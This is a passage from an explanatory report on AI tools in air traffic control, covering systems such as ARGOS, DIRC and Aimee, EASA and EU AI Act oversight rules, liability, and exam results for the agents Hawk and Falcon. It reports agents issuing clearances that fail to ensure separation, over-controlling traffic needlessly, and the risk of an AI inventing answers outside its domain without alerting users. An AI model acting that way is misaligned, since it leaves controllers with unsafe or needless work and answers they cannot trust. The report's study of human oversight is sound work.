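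EUROCONTROL defends this by saying that controllers already do not watch every aircraft at every moment, and that ARGOS could call them back when necessary. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a controller who looks away from an aircraft today generally knows what clearance it has, having given it or taken it over from a colleague. A controller whom ARGOS called back might first have to find out what it had done and why. The designers seem to have seen this problem, since they wanted ARGOS to answer questions such as why an aircraft is on a heading instead of flying directly to its exit point, and what rate of climb the software has assumed.

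Like any area controller, ARGOS tries to send each aircraft directly to its exit point, let it climb as soon as possible and descend as late as possible, and keep it inside the sector. It also leaves more space between aircraft when it predicts further ahead, because predictions become less certain. Peter Hendrickx, the centre's head of development, gives the distances in *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC* as 5 nautical miles for the present moment, 6 miles for one minute ahead and 8 miles for eight minutes ahead. A 20-knot error in the software's estimate of one aircraft's speed would put its predicted position off by about 2.7 miles after eight minutes, which the 3 extra miles would just cover. In 2019 the requirement at eight minutes was 6.5 miles.

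The centre also plans to send clearances as data messages and compare them with information the aircraft transmits, such as the level its crew has selected. This comparison could reveal that a crew had set the wrong level, but not that the clearance itself was wrong.

Only parts of ARGOS can be called AI. Carvell and colleagues note that it finds solutions using heuristics, or rules of thumb, rather than the latest AI techniques. Machine learning helps predict how fast aircraft will fly, climb and descend. The centre has also trained a model to distinguish basic flights from complex ones, and safety depends heavily on that distinction. If software classes a difficult flight as basic, ARGOS may act on it without any controller knowing there was something to check. At night, when traffic is light, a controller would probably have time to recover from such a mistake, but that time will shrink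 as the centre extends ARGOS to busier hours.

Carvell and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that ARGOS was still under development and not in operation.

### DIRC divides the work by task

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) recently finished LOKI, a four-year project on how people and AI could work together in control rooms and cockpits. One result was the Digital Interactive Reliable Controller (DIRC). According to Military Aerospace's *DLR studies human-AI collaboration for future flight operations*, DIRC performs selected tasks by itself and coordinates with the human controller on how to divide the work.

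DIRC does not wait for approval on the tasks it has taken on, so the controller is at most on the loop for those. For the remaining tasks, the controller decides as before. When work is divided by task, the controller and DIRC may both be dealing with the same aircraft, a problem that ARGOS partly avoids by dividing work by flight. Suppose DIRC handled routine climbs while the controller handled turns. The controller might leave two aircraft on crossing tracks because one was safely below the other, and DIRC might then clear the lower one to climb. To prevent this, each needs information about what the other is relying on, much as a planner and a tactical controller do now.

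In DLR simulations, human controllers working with DIRC managed up to 25% more traffic than the maximum workload currently defined for the sector. If the limit were 40 aircraft an hour, this would mean up to 50.

"Up to" indicates the best result, not the average. Military Aerospace does not give the number of controllers, the length of the exercise or the number of separation losses, or mention whether the same controllers also tried the heavier traffic without DIRC. Controllers in a simulator may be able to exceed a sector's official limit without help. If they could handle 46 aircraft an hour unaided for the length of an exercise, DIRC would account for only four of the ten extra. The result justifies further trials, but a provider could not yet use it to decide how many flights to accept.

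### A tower system that only warns

Airport controllers have even less time, and they can see much of what they need to know from the window. In 2025, NATS was testing a system called Aimee at Heathrow, and there were also tests at Singapore's Changi Airport. Searidge Technologies, which NATS owns, equipped Aimee with cameras that cover the whole airfield. According to Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?*, Aimee combines the video with other data, including transcribed speech from pilots, and alerts the controller to possible conflicts. It checks, for example, whether an aircraft's tail has cleared the runway.

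Suppose the tail has not cleared the runway, and another aircraft, 2 nautical miles from landing at 140 knots, will reach it in about 50 seconds. Aimee would warn the controller but not propose an action. The controller would make the entire decision, with less than a minute to choose between waiting a little longer and telling the arriving pilot to abandon the landing. Scientific American mentions that Aimee might itself make such decisions someday, if the UK regulator were satisfied that this was safe.

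Atrak, a Czech company, has developed a newer system of cameras, sensors and AI tools that could let controllers in a single centre serve several airports. It has been testing the system under real operating conditions at Prague's main airport for more than 18 months, according to Boursorama's *CSG dévoile une tour de contrôle numérique dopée à l'intelligence artificielle*.

### A cockpit system that waits for one word

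Merlin Pilot, software from Merlin Labs, receives instructions from a controller. Muntean flew with it in a small Cessna labelled "experimental". Someone playing a controller radioed an instruction, which the software interpreted with a language model and answered in a computerised voice. The test pilot said "Authorize", and the aircraft began to turn.

The pilot is clearly in the loop here, but makes only a narrow decision, because the controller has already chosen the turn. The pilot checks whether the software has understood the instruction and whether the turn is safe, and probably has only seconds to do so, since controllers expect pilots to comply promptly. On the final approach, the same software continually made small corrections for a crosswind until it reached the runway. The pilot could not authorise each correction and was instead on the loop, watching and ready to take over.

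Merlin Labs has made hundreds of test flights and is seeking FAA certification. It also has a contract worth more than $100 million to eventually bring its system to US Air Force cargo aircraft. The LOKI project produced a more modest cockpit assistant, which suggests other routes or airports in an emergency and leaves the flying to the crew. Pilots in the project wanted to know the assistant's limits and the reasons for its recommendations before they would rely on it.

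### Does any system in use choose clearances for controllers?

In January 2026, Carvell and colleagues claimed that no existing system automated controllers' decision-making, and that the tools in use did not suggest what action to take. SMART, which has since gone into service, does suggest actions, but to managers rather than to the controllers who issue clearances to aircraft. The claim was about those controllers, so SMART would contradict it only if "air traffic control" included planning traffic flows.

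None of the other systems contradicts the claim either. Aimee warns without proposing anything, and Merlin Pilot carries out clearances that a controller has chosen. DIRC, Project Bluebird's agents, the CODA digital assistant and the system that proposed solutions to controllers in Europe's MAHALO experiments have run in simulation. ARGOS is the most likely to make the claim untrue. Even if Maastricht introduced only the part that proposes solutions, controllers would have a tool that suggests what to do, and ARGOS's automatic handling of basic traffic would go well beyond that.

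| System | What it takes in | What it puts out | Who acts on the output | Time available | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART (US) | About 200 data streams, including weather, schedules, flight paths and staffing | Recommended routes and departure times | Local traffic managers, after two reviews by FAA staff | Usually hours, sometimes days or weeks | Operational; in all 22 en route centres since 10 November 2026 |
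| ARGOS (Maastricht) | Flight data and predicted flight paths | Conflict-free solutions; clearances for basic traffic | The controller in complex traffic; ARGOS itself in basic traffic | Minutes | Prototype; not in operation in January 2026 |
| DIRC (Germany) | Simulated sector traffic | Completed tasks, divided with the controller | DIRC for its own tasks; the controller for the rest | Minutes | Simulation |
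| Aimee (Heathrow and Changi) | Video, flight data and transcribed radio speech | Warnings | The tower controller | Often less than a minute | On trial in 2025 |
| Merlin Pilot (cockpit) | Spoken radio instructions and flight data | Radio replies and control of the aircraft | The pilot authorises turns and supervises the landing | Seconds | Experimental flights; seeking certification |

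## What do regulators require of the human and of the AI?

The European Union has detailed plans for regulating AI in control rooms, but most of them are still proposals. A provider that wanted to introduce ARGOS or DIRC today would follow the general rules for changing an air traffic system. EU Regulation 2017/373 requires the provider to notify its regulator of the change and assess whether the service will still be safe. The assessment must cover equipment, procedures and people together, so testing the software alone is not enough. However, the regulation has no specific requirements for software that learned its behaviour from data. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, is now writing them, and its starting point is how much authority the software has.

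### One conflict at every level

In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) divides AI into four levels. Level 0 systems collect and analyse information without a direct user and play no part in decisions. Level 1 systems help a person gather information, analyse it or decide. Level 2 systems take decisions or actions automatically while a person oversees them. Level 3 systems work with little or no human intervention during operation. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade article on the proposed rules, also describes two sub-levels in each of Levels 1 to 3.

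An invented flight, IVB995, can illustrate them. Its pilot wants to climb from flight level 320 to flight level 400, and DJK0905 will cross its path at flight level 360.

| Level | What the system does about the conflict | Who holds authority |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Analyses last year's traffic overnight and finds that many conflicts occur at this crossing | The controller; the analysis plays no part in today's decision |
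| 1A: assistance | Shows that IVB995 will meet DJK0905 if it climbs without stopping | The controller, who must find a solution |
| 1B: assistance with decisions | Also proposes stopping the climb at level 340 | The controller, who accepts the proposal or chooses something else |
| 2A: cooperation | Told by the controller to keep IVB995 below DJK0905, selects level 340, sends the clearance and reports back | The controller, who sets the aim and can countermand the clearance |
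| 2B: collaboration | Finds the conflict, sends the clearance, and agrees with the controller who will handle which aircraft | Shared, though the controller can overrule the system |
| 3A: advanced automation with override | Runs the sector and solves the conflict | The system, unless a person, perhaps at another site, steps in |
| 3B: advanced automation without override | Runs the sector and solves the conflict | The system alone |

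The controller is in the loop at Level 1B and on the loop at Level 2B. Level 2A is a mixture, because the controller chooses the aim but the software chooses and issues the clearance.

IFATCA, the controllers' federation, draws on EASA's work to distinguish cooperation (Level 2A) from collaboration (Level 2B). A cooperating system helps the controller towards the controller's own goal, and the two need not share an understanding of the situation. A collaborating system works with the controller towards a common goal. The controller and system must exchange information about the traffic and change their plans and division of work as the situation changes, so Level 2B requires much more communication than 2A.

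Aimee, the tower system at Heathrow, would be at Level 1A because it only warns. The part of ARGOS that proposes solutions would be at Level 1B. DIRC looks like Level 2B, since it coordinates with the controller on how to divide the work. The automatic part of ARGOS is harder to place because a controller is present, as at Level 2, but need not know about every decision, which is closer to Level 3A.

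EASA would use the classification to decide what evidence a developer must supply, and would adjust the requirement for how serious a failure could be. The adjustment is needed because a 1B tool that proposes headings in a crowded sector could do more harm than a 2A tool that sends routine radio frequency changes.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers. It cautioned against rules that could seem to give AI even limited operational authority. On that view, Level 1B is the highest acceptable level. EASA's classification, however, treats Level 2 as a legitimate design, though it does not guarantee that EASA will approve any particular system.

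### How developers would show that an AI is sound

EASA published its first draft rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. According to AVweb, the draft sets general standards for assurance, human factors and ethics, and applies to systems that assist people or cooperate with them.

Assurance is evidence that a system does its job safely under its intended operating conditions. For conventional software, engineers write detailed requirements and trace each one to the code that fulfils it. They cannot do this for a learned model, because nobody wrote its behaviour line by line, so EASA would also examine the data and the learning process. This is a sensible response to the problem of the 30 million test hours. Good evidence about how developers built a system does not provide a failure rate, but it can support a safety case that testing alone cannot complete.

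Developers would first define the operational domain, such as jets above a certain level in normal weather. They would then show that their data represent that domain, record where the data came from, and keep training data separate from testing data. If they divided recorded climbs at random, two similar aircraft that climbed through the same wind ten minutes apart may end up on opposite sides of the division. The model would then be tested on a case nearly identical to one it was trained on, and its score would be misleadingly high. Training on January to September and testing on October to December would be harder and give a more realistic score.

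Developers would also have to set measurable performance indicators and monitor them after the system enters service. EASA told Halldale that it would at first limit how critical an AI system's function may be, and would not let a system keep learning in operation. A model that altered itself every night would soon differ from the one the regulator had examined. Developers could instead retrain a model offline and introduce the new version through a documented change. However, a fixed model may get worse as traffic changes. If a provider redesigned its routes, a model trained on the old ones might predict climbs badly until somebody noticed and replaced it.

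### What the controller must be able to understand and do

EASA's 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, separates explanations of an AI for developers and for people analysing events afterwards from explanations for the user during operations. An investigator may have weeks to study why a model chose level 340, but a controller may have only ten seconds and would be better served by a line on the display connecting aircraft IVB995 and DJK0905 than by a list of the model's inputs. EASA asks only that the level of explanation suit the situation, which leaves much for developers and controllers to settle by experiment. IFATCA wants controllers to be able to understand recommendations but sees no need to train them in how the software is programmed.

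A controller also needs to know when the system is outside its operational domain. ECA warns that an AI may then stop giving answers, or may invent them without alerting the user. Invented answers are more dangerous, because a blank display at least prompts the controller to take over.

EASA's paper for Asian and Pacific regulators states that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough and that the role has to be workable, with training, clear responsibility, alerts, and a way to override the system and recover from its failures. It suggests that regulators ask whether the role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal operations.

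The same paper has a rule for AI tools that aviation organisations use in their work. A tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs, but it does if people rely on those outputs for safety without such checks. A controller's approval would often not count as this kind of verification. A controller who checks a proposed climb against the same predicted flight paths the tool used to propose it is not checking independently, and one who has only ten seconds is probably not checking fully.

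### When the software checks the controller

The 2024 concept paper also sets objectives for human-AI teaming, some of which IFATCA summarises. If a procedure requires someone to validate an AI decision, the system should be able to ask the user for a cross-check. It should be able to process a rejection and act on it. It should also be able to detect when the user is making poor decisions under time pressure, then alert and assist them.

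For IVB995, a cross-check could be a message asking the controller to confirm the stop at level 340 before the system sends the instruction. If the controller rejects the stop and clears IVB995 to 380 instead, the system has to recalculate everything that assumed the stop at 340. It may, for example, have planned another aircraft's descent on that assumption.

Detecting the controller's poor decisions is harder still. The controller may have agreed something by telephone with the next sector, or heard hesitation in a pilot's voice, and software without this information can mistake a sound decision for a poor one. Even a fairly accurate system would often raise false alarms. Suppose 1 clearance in 1,000 is a poor decision, and the software flags 90% of the poor decisions and 1% of the good ones. In 10,000 clearances, it would flag 9 of the 10 poor decisions and raise about 100 false alarms,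 so only about one alert in twelve would be right. To make half of the alerts right, the developers would have to reduce the false alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,100.

Controllers already accept a machine that checks them, since short-term conflict alert warns when two aircraft are about to come too close, whoever caused the danger. Judging several minutes earlier that a decision is poor is a much wider task. IFATCA concludes that developers cannot meet the teaming objectives without involving controllers. It wants them included from the first discussion of whether a tool is needed, and complains that they often join only when simulations begin.

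### Ethics, and what aviation professionals accept

EASA's ethics objectives cover privacy, unfair bias, effects on society and the environment, gaps in competence and the loss of skills. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* connects these objectives to the EU AI Act's articles on risk management, data, transparency and human oversight. In a control room, unfair bias might arise if an agent rewarded for saving total flying time repeatedly held down the slowest type of aircraft, and so delayed the same few airlines every day. Loss of skills is as much a safety matter as an ethical one, because it determines whether a controller can still take over. IFATCA argues that a provider that allows skills to decline should reduce traffic after a system failure to what its controllers can then handle.

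EASA surveyed aviation professionals on how comfortable they were with eight hypothetical uses of AI. According to Airport Industry-News, average acceptance was 4.4 out of 7. Respondents worried about accountability, loss of skills and the limits of AI's performance, and most wanted EASA and national authorities to supervise AI firmly. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that 66.7% rejected at least one of the eight uses.

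The 66.7% figure overstates respondents' hostility because it includes anyone who rejected even one of the eight scenarios. If every respondent had the same probability q of rejecting each scenario, independently of the others, then 1 − (1 − q)⁸ = 0.667, so q is about 13%. Real answers are not independent, but the calculation shows that fairly infrequent rejections could produce the 66.7%. The survey measured opinions about imagined uses across aviation, so a provider cannot use it to predict how its own controllers would respond to a tool they had tried.

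### Where the rules stand

None of this is binding yet. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation, and comments eventually closed in March 2026. On 10 September 2026, AVweb reported that EASA had not yet published its responses.

The draft is also generic. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, its plan for the whole rulemaking task, lists the regulations it intends to amend, including those on air traffic services, ground equipment and controller licensing. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to adapt the general framework to individual areas of aviation. That proposal did not appear in EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* at the end of May, and was still to come in September. Any new requirements for controllers' licences and training would belong in it. According to IFATCA's 2025 paper, controllers receive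 no formal training in AI.

Another gap is in which AI methods the rules cover. EASA's plan bases the rules on the 2024 concept paper, which deals only with machine learning and did not yet extend to reinforcement learning. The regulatory team of CAE, a training company, told Halldale that the first proposal explains supervised models, which learn from examples with known answers, and unsupervised models, which find patterns in data without them. The draft should therefore suit a model that predicts climbs from past flights. It probably leaves out the main methods researchers have tried for choosing clearances, which are reinforcement learning, Hawk's written rules and Falcon's search for the best plan. EASA counts expert rules and optimisation as AI, so it seems to have postponed these methods rather than excluded them.

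On 3 June 2026, EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules or logic. It also extends to Level 3, where the human user may be at a remote location or absent (EASA, 2026). Concept papers are guidance, not law, but EASA already applies them to some certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a particular product.

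### How the EU AI Act reaches a control room

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems. It applies these directly to some products, such as toys and medical devices. For civil aviation, it relies mainly on the sector's own legislation to incorporate them (Mondaq, 2026). Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation law so that the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements "into account" when it adopts detailed aviation rules on AI safety components. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's response to those requirements.

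One of them, Article 14, requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice malfunctions, and interpret its output correctly. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. They must be free to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and they must be able to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

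Several of these demands are harder to meet in air traffic control than in an office. A bank can reverse a refused loan the next day, but once a climb has brought two aircraft close together, a controller can only issue another clearance. The aircraft also keep flying when an agent is stopped, so the safe state must keep them separated for some minutes without further instructions. Level 3B appears incompatible with Article 14 as written, because nobody can override the system. However, a duty to take the article into account leaves EASA and the Commission some room in how aviation rules reflect it.

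Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 delayed the high-risk requirements. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists by purpose, such as recruitment and some critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to safety components in products covered by sector legislation. The later date is more relevant to aviation, but Article 14 will not apply to control rooms then unless the aviation rules are ready.

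The amendments also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A function that only assists users or improves performance is no longer automatically high-risk, provided its failure would not endanger health or safety. A conflict-resolution tool would probably still count as a safety component even though a controller approves each proposal, since a bad proposal could contribute to a collision. It is less clear whether a flow-planning tool would. In draft guidance on the uses listed by purpose, the Commission similarly treats a specific recommendation to a human as playing a "decisive role", so a person's final approval does not exempt the system.

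### The American and British approaches

The FAA runs air traffic control in the United States and also regulates aviation safety, so it was the customer, operator and overseer of SMART. A separate office within the FAA oversees the air traffic service, but these overlapping roles help explain why lawmakers asked to see the safety evaluation. A European provider would have to present its case to an outside authority.

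The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) proposes working within existing aviation safety methods and starting with lower-risk uses. It distinguishes "learned" AI, which developers fix before use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in operation. EASA's ban on learning in operation rests on the same distinction. The two agencies differ more in how they describe the relationship between people and AI. The FAA recommends treating AI as a tool and avoiding language that personifies it, whereas EASA's Level 2 describes human-AI teaming. The FAA's wording makes it clearer that responsibility stays with people, while EASA's gives designers more guidance on what information the software and the controller need to exchange. The two approaches may converge, since according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* the FAA belonged to the group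 that helped develop NPA 2025-07.

The UK left EASA after Brexit but kept much of the EU's aviation law, including the regulation on changes to air traffic systems. NATS would therefore have to show the Civil Aviation Authority that a new AI system was safe, but EASA's new AI rules would not apply automatically. The authority's strategy follows five principles that the UK government set out for all regulators in 2023: safety and robustness, transparency, fairness, accountability, and people's ability to contest a decision and obtain redress. Such principles can accommodate a rule-based agent as easily as a learned one, which EASA's first proposal probably does not. But they give developers much less guidance on what evidence to collect, which is one reason British researchers have turned to the rules for training human controllers.

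### Who answers when a controller follows or refuses the advice

Regulators can decide who has authority over a clearance, but courts and employers decide who is held responsible for it afterwards. An employer may discipline a controller, a regulator may suspend a licence, a prosecutor may bring charges, and victims may claim compensation. Different people can be held responsible in each case. IFATCA notes that existing law has ways to assign liability to a person at fault, an organisation or a designer. Existing law does not deal specifically with people and automated systems acting together, and who is liable depends on each state's legal system.

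Suppose an AI proposes a turn, the controller accepts it, and two aircraft lose separation. If the conflict was plain on the display, the controller may be at fault for not looking. If the AI used false data that the controller could not check, IFATCA's policy is that the controller should not be held accountable. If the provider had increased traffic so much that nobody could examine each proposal, its managers should bear much of the responsibility. If the software had a defect, its manufacturer may be liable. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so injured people may claim compensation for a defect without proving that the manufacturer was negligent.

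In 2007, a Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees, three of them managers, over the Überlingen collision. The case shows that someone other than the controller on duty can be criminally liable for arranging a night shift badly. The controller had died before the verdicts, so it is unclear how the court would have divided the blame between him and the four employees.

IFATCA warns that a controller who refuses advice and then loses separation can expect to be blamed, and the way refusals are recorded makes this worse. Suppose a controller refuses 100 proposals and is right about 98. Investigators would see the two mistakes, each with a log of the advice the controller refused, but not the 98 correct refusals, because those caused no incident. A provider that wanted controllers to feel free to refuse advice would have to review the correct refusals too.

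Aviation tries to handle such cases through "just culture", under which organisations do not punish honest errors but do act on gross negligence and deliberate violations. IFATCA thinks these terms need new definitions for work with AI. It is unclear, for example, whether accepting 50 proposals in a row without checking them would be an honest error or negligence, particularly if the provider set the pace. IFATCA recommends that, before a tool enters service, organisations settle each party's duties, the performance expected for each task, and the consequences of different kinds of error.

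IFATCA demands that controllers' responsibility fall as automation rises, but it relies on two measures that can conflict: the level of automation and the controller's ability to intervene. A controller with eight seconds to approve a Level 1B proposal has full formal authority but little ability to judge it, while one overseeing a Level 2A system may have four minutes to override a clearance. Ability to intervene is the fairer measure, and it would also stop a provider from making controllers responsible just by adding an approval button.

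Any responsibility controllers lose has to pass to someone else, but IFATCA's policy does not specify who. EASA's paper advises authorities to ask who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation, but does not answer the question.

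## What can experienced controllers judge that a numerical score misses?

Experienced controllers can judge whether aircraft would have stayed apart if a pilot had responded late or climbed slowly. The simplest safety score for an AI agent counts how often it lets two aircraft come closer than the separation minimum, so it does not measure this. In 2025, Project Bluebird's agents Hawk and Falcon took a version of the exam that NATS sets its trainee controllers. The examiners considered what would have happened if pilots had been slow, and graded both agents unsatisfactory on safety, although their published comments mention no loss of separation by either agent.

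### A climb that succeeds and is still unsafe

Carvell and colleagues, who designed the version of the exam for AI agents, describe ensured separation as a fail-safe way of working. The separation should hold regardless of the weather or how quickly the pilot responds.

Suppose two aircraft are approaching head-on, 30 nautical miles apart and closing at 15 miles a minute. One is at flight level 250. The other is 1,000 feet below it, at level 240, and has to climb 2,000 feet to level 260. Between leaving level 240 and reaching level 260, it will have less than 1,000 feet of vertical separation from the first aircraft, so the two must stay at least 5 miles apart. They will be 5 miles apart in 100 seconds.

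If the pilot starts at once and climbs at 2,000 feet a minute, the climb takes 60 seconds. It ends with the aircraft 15 miles apart, 40 seconds before they are within 5 miles of each other. If the pilot starts 30 seconds late and climbs at 1,500 feet a minute, the climb ends after 110 seconds. At 100 seconds the aircraft are 5 miles apart and only 750 feet apart in height, so they lose separation. They regain it ten seconds later, when they are 2.5 miles apart and ten seconds from passing each other.

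A simulator that includes only the pilot who responds promptly records a success. An instructor would mark the clearance as unsafe in both cases, because the controller gave the same instruction with the same information and could not know how the pilot would respond. The controller could have ensured separation by keeping the lower aircraft at level 240 until the two had passed and were 5 miles apart again, 140 seconds from the start. That flight would have spent a little over two minutes longer at a less economical level.

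A shortfall of 500 feet a minute is ordinary. Pepper and colleagues compared predictions with a week of real descents by Boeing 737-800s, the most common aircraft in London's area airspace. The standard industry model mispredicted the rate of descent by an average of 1,009 feet a minute. Their own model, fitted to local traffic, was off by 566. Climbs are easier to predict, but a controller still cannot count on an exact rate.

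### Could a better score catch it?

The London digital twin, the simulation in which Hawk and Falcon took the exam, measures losses of separation, indicators of assured safety, fuel use, how far flights depart from their ideal paths, compliance with agreed exit conditions, and the number of clearances an agent issues. But Pepper and colleagues think such scores cannot fully capture whether an agent's intentions were appropriate, so they also built displays that let controllers watch an agent and question what it does.

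Software could catch the head-on climb by simulating it many times with different delays and climb rates, much as Kent and colleagues intend their agent Mallard to do. Mallard would also tie instructions to aircraft positions rather than times. For example, it would turn an aircraft only once that aircraft was more than 5 miles from another. If the aircraft were slower than predicted, the turn would come later.

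The designers would still have to choose which delays and climb rates to simulate. In the example, the aircraft needs to climb at more than 1,200 feet a minute if it responds immediately, more than about 1,700 after a 30-second delay, and more than 3,000 after a 60-second delay. If the designers allow for too little variation, the agent will issue unsafe clearances, but if they allow for too much, it will refuse clearances that any competent controller would give. Controllers learn how much variation to allow for from instruction and practice, and Carvell and colleagues believe that neither industry nor academic research has turned this kind of judgement into usable numbers.

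### Adapting the trainees' exam for software

NATS's new trainees spend five months on a course called Area Basic. They take classroom lessons and control traffic in about 30 simulated exercises set in Medway, a fictional sector, while someone plays the pilots over a radio link. Instructors grade the trainees in six areas of competence. UK law sets out what this training must cover. NATS tests 39 of the legal objectives through practical exercises and others, such as aviation law, through written and oral exams.

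Carvell and colleagues adapted the practical part for software and named the result Machine Basic Training. In 15 workshops over about a year, working controllers and instructors helped them decide what an agent should have to do. They tried to drop only what would complicate the engineering and wasn't part of the central task of keeping aircraft apart and guiding them through the sector.

| Competency | What instructors examine in an agent | What the researchers left out or simplified |
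|---|---|---|
| Safety | Ensuring separation; solving catch-up, crossing and head-on conflicts | Telling pilots about nearby traffic |
| Controlling | Choosing turns, climbs and descents that suit the aircraft and the next sector; correcting its own errors | Checking the identity and height of arriving aircraft; wind, which the researchers can switch off |
| Planning | Predicting conflicts, setting priorities, issuing clearances in time | Keeping the flight strips up to date |
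| Coordination | Meeting the agreed exit level, or revising the agreement in time | Negotiating with other sectors; most agreements are already in place |
| Communication | Transferring aircraft to the next sector in time | Radio phrases, clear speech, checking that pilots repeat instructions correctly |
| Human factors | Nothing yet | Attitude to training, recovery from mistakes |

Agents can practise on the course's training exercises as often as their developers like, but the exam exercises are hidden from them, as they are from human trainees. An instructor who knows what is out of scope writes a report on each of the three half-hour exam exercises, grading every competency as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved.

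A certified assessor then reads the reports together and decides whether each competency is satisfactory. The agent must be satisfactory in all of them to pass. There is no fixed passing total, and the assessor looks into every grade below "fully achieved". An isolated slip is unlikely to fail a candidate, but a repeated error or a flaw in technique may. Suppose two candidates each receive "mostly achieved" twice for Safety. One made two unrelated slips, while the other twice climbed an aircraft through occupied levels without a safe margin. Their average scores are identical, but the assessor has much more reason to fail the second candidate.

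### How Hawk and Falcon choose clearances

In one practice exercise, two aircraft have to exchange levels. Hawk follows its written rules and first turns each aircraft onto a heading that takes it clear of the other, so the two can then change levels safely. An instructor would recognise this technique. Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* that Hawk does not plan beyond its next clearance, although controllers can look back at its past clearances and judge whether it behaves as if it had a plan.

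Falcon plans each aircraft's whole path through the sector. When an aircraft enters, Falcon looks for its most efficient path and identifies the other aircraft that restrict it, then the aircraft that restrict those. It then optimises the whole group's plans together. Falcon's developers required every plan to meet the agreed exit level but let the search vary the route.

### The grades

Both agents took the exam in January 2025. Hawk took it again in August, after its developers revised its rules in response to the examiners' comments. Carvell and colleagues give no August grades for Falcon.

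| Agent and date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Hawk, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory |

Neither agent has passed. In January both scored above the lowest grade in every competency, but human students on the course are expected to get nearly full marks in each exercise. Falcon had a perfect score for Coordination, as expected, because it may only consider plans with the right exit level. Hawk scored higher than Falcon for Controlling in the individual runs, although the assessor found both unsatisfactory overall.

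One of the agents may be more capable than its January grades suggest. In *Exploring the potential of AI*, an interview published by CANSO, the trade body for air navigation service providers, Richard Cannon of NATS says the team had to limit how far ahead one agent planned so that it could keep up with a real-time exam. The agent then struggled with long-term planning and failed. Cannon, who does not name the agent, attributes the failure to a lack of processing power rather than to its method. His explanation is plausible, though he has a stake in the project, but faster code would not explain Hawk's improvement, which followed changes to its rules.

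### What the comments add to the grades

Some of Hawk's faults in January would have shown up in a numerical score, because software can count missed exit levels. Three aircraft missed theirs across two exercises, and one was so far off that it affected two other sectors above. The assessor added that Hawk had not tried to send that aircraft round in a circle to lose height, which a competent controller might have done. In August every aircraft reached its agreed level.

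Hawk's planning is harder to express as a score. In January the assessor could see that Hawk had detected conflicts and had short-term plans for them, but was not always convinced that it had accounted for the wider traffic. In August Hawk was moving aircraft into position early, or holding them at a safe first level until the next level was clearly available. Both versions might have kept the same aircraft apart, but the August version would have had more options if something had changed.

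On Safety, the assessor found that neither Falcon nor Hawk lost separation between aircraft, but both failed to ensure it, Falcon in multiple situations and Hawk six times. Hawk also issued one unsafe clearance, which it then tried to correct with headings.

Six failures in 90 minutes is four an hour. Suppose, for illustration, that one such failure in 100 would end in a loss of separation in live traffic. The agent would then lose separation about once every 25 hours in operation. But the probability of seeing no loss among six failures is 0.99⁶, or 94%, so an exam that counted only losses would nearly always give this agent a perfect safety score. The instructors could find the weakness in 90 minutes because they were looking for unsafe clearances, which are far more common than the losses they cause. The exam cannot establish the true proportion of failures that would end in a loss. It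 can show that an agent is not ready, but a clean result would come nowhere near proving the very low failure rate that air traffic control needs.

### Too much caution is a fault too

Controllers object to unnecessary caution as well as to unsafe clearances, whereas a count of unsafe clearances alone might reward the most cautious agent. Procter and colleagues asked controllers to think aloud while they watched the agents Hawk and Falcon run a simulated sector. The display marked the aircraft that each agent identified as relevant to its decision. The session was informal and produced no grades, and the paper does not report how many controllers took part.

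At one point Hawk treated an aircraft called TomJet as relevant because a faster one was following it. The controllers disagreed, since the difference in speed was only 12 knots, "which is basically nothing". At that difference, the faster aircraft gains one mile every five minutes. If the two were 10 miles apart, the gap would take 25 minutes to shrink to 5, and both would probably have left the sector by then. A safety score would not have reflected this mistake, because paying attention to a harmless aircraft does not cause a loss of separation. An efficiency measure might have recorded a small delay, but would not have shown that Hawk had misjudged the catch-up.

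The controllers were also baffled that Hawk kept another aircraft, AKK8, on a heading when it could have resumed its own route. They considered this over-controlling. Counting clearances would have been misleading here, because releasing AKK8 takes one more clearance than leaving it on the heading. The controller also has to remember an aircraft on a heading, since it will keep flying that way until somebody turns it.

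Controllers may sometimes mark an agent down just because its style is unfamiliar. Carvell and colleagues say Hawk got better marks for Controlling because experts had supplied many of its techniques. Falcon tends to choose highly optimised paths, whereas instructors teach ordered and repeatable ones. An unusual plan from Falcon could lose marks under Controlling even if it kept aircraft separated and saved fuel.

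Order has good practical value, at least while people remain involved. A controller with ten seconds to judge a proposal can check a familiar manoeuvre much faster than an unusual one, and a controller who has to take over needs to understand what each aircraft is doing. The next sector also has to deal with whatever traffic it receives. These reasons would weaken if software controlled several neighbouring sectors and nobody had to understand its plans. Instructors' grades for Controlling are therefore better evidence of whether an agent can work among human controllers than of whether its plans are the best possible.

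### Do instructors agree with one another?

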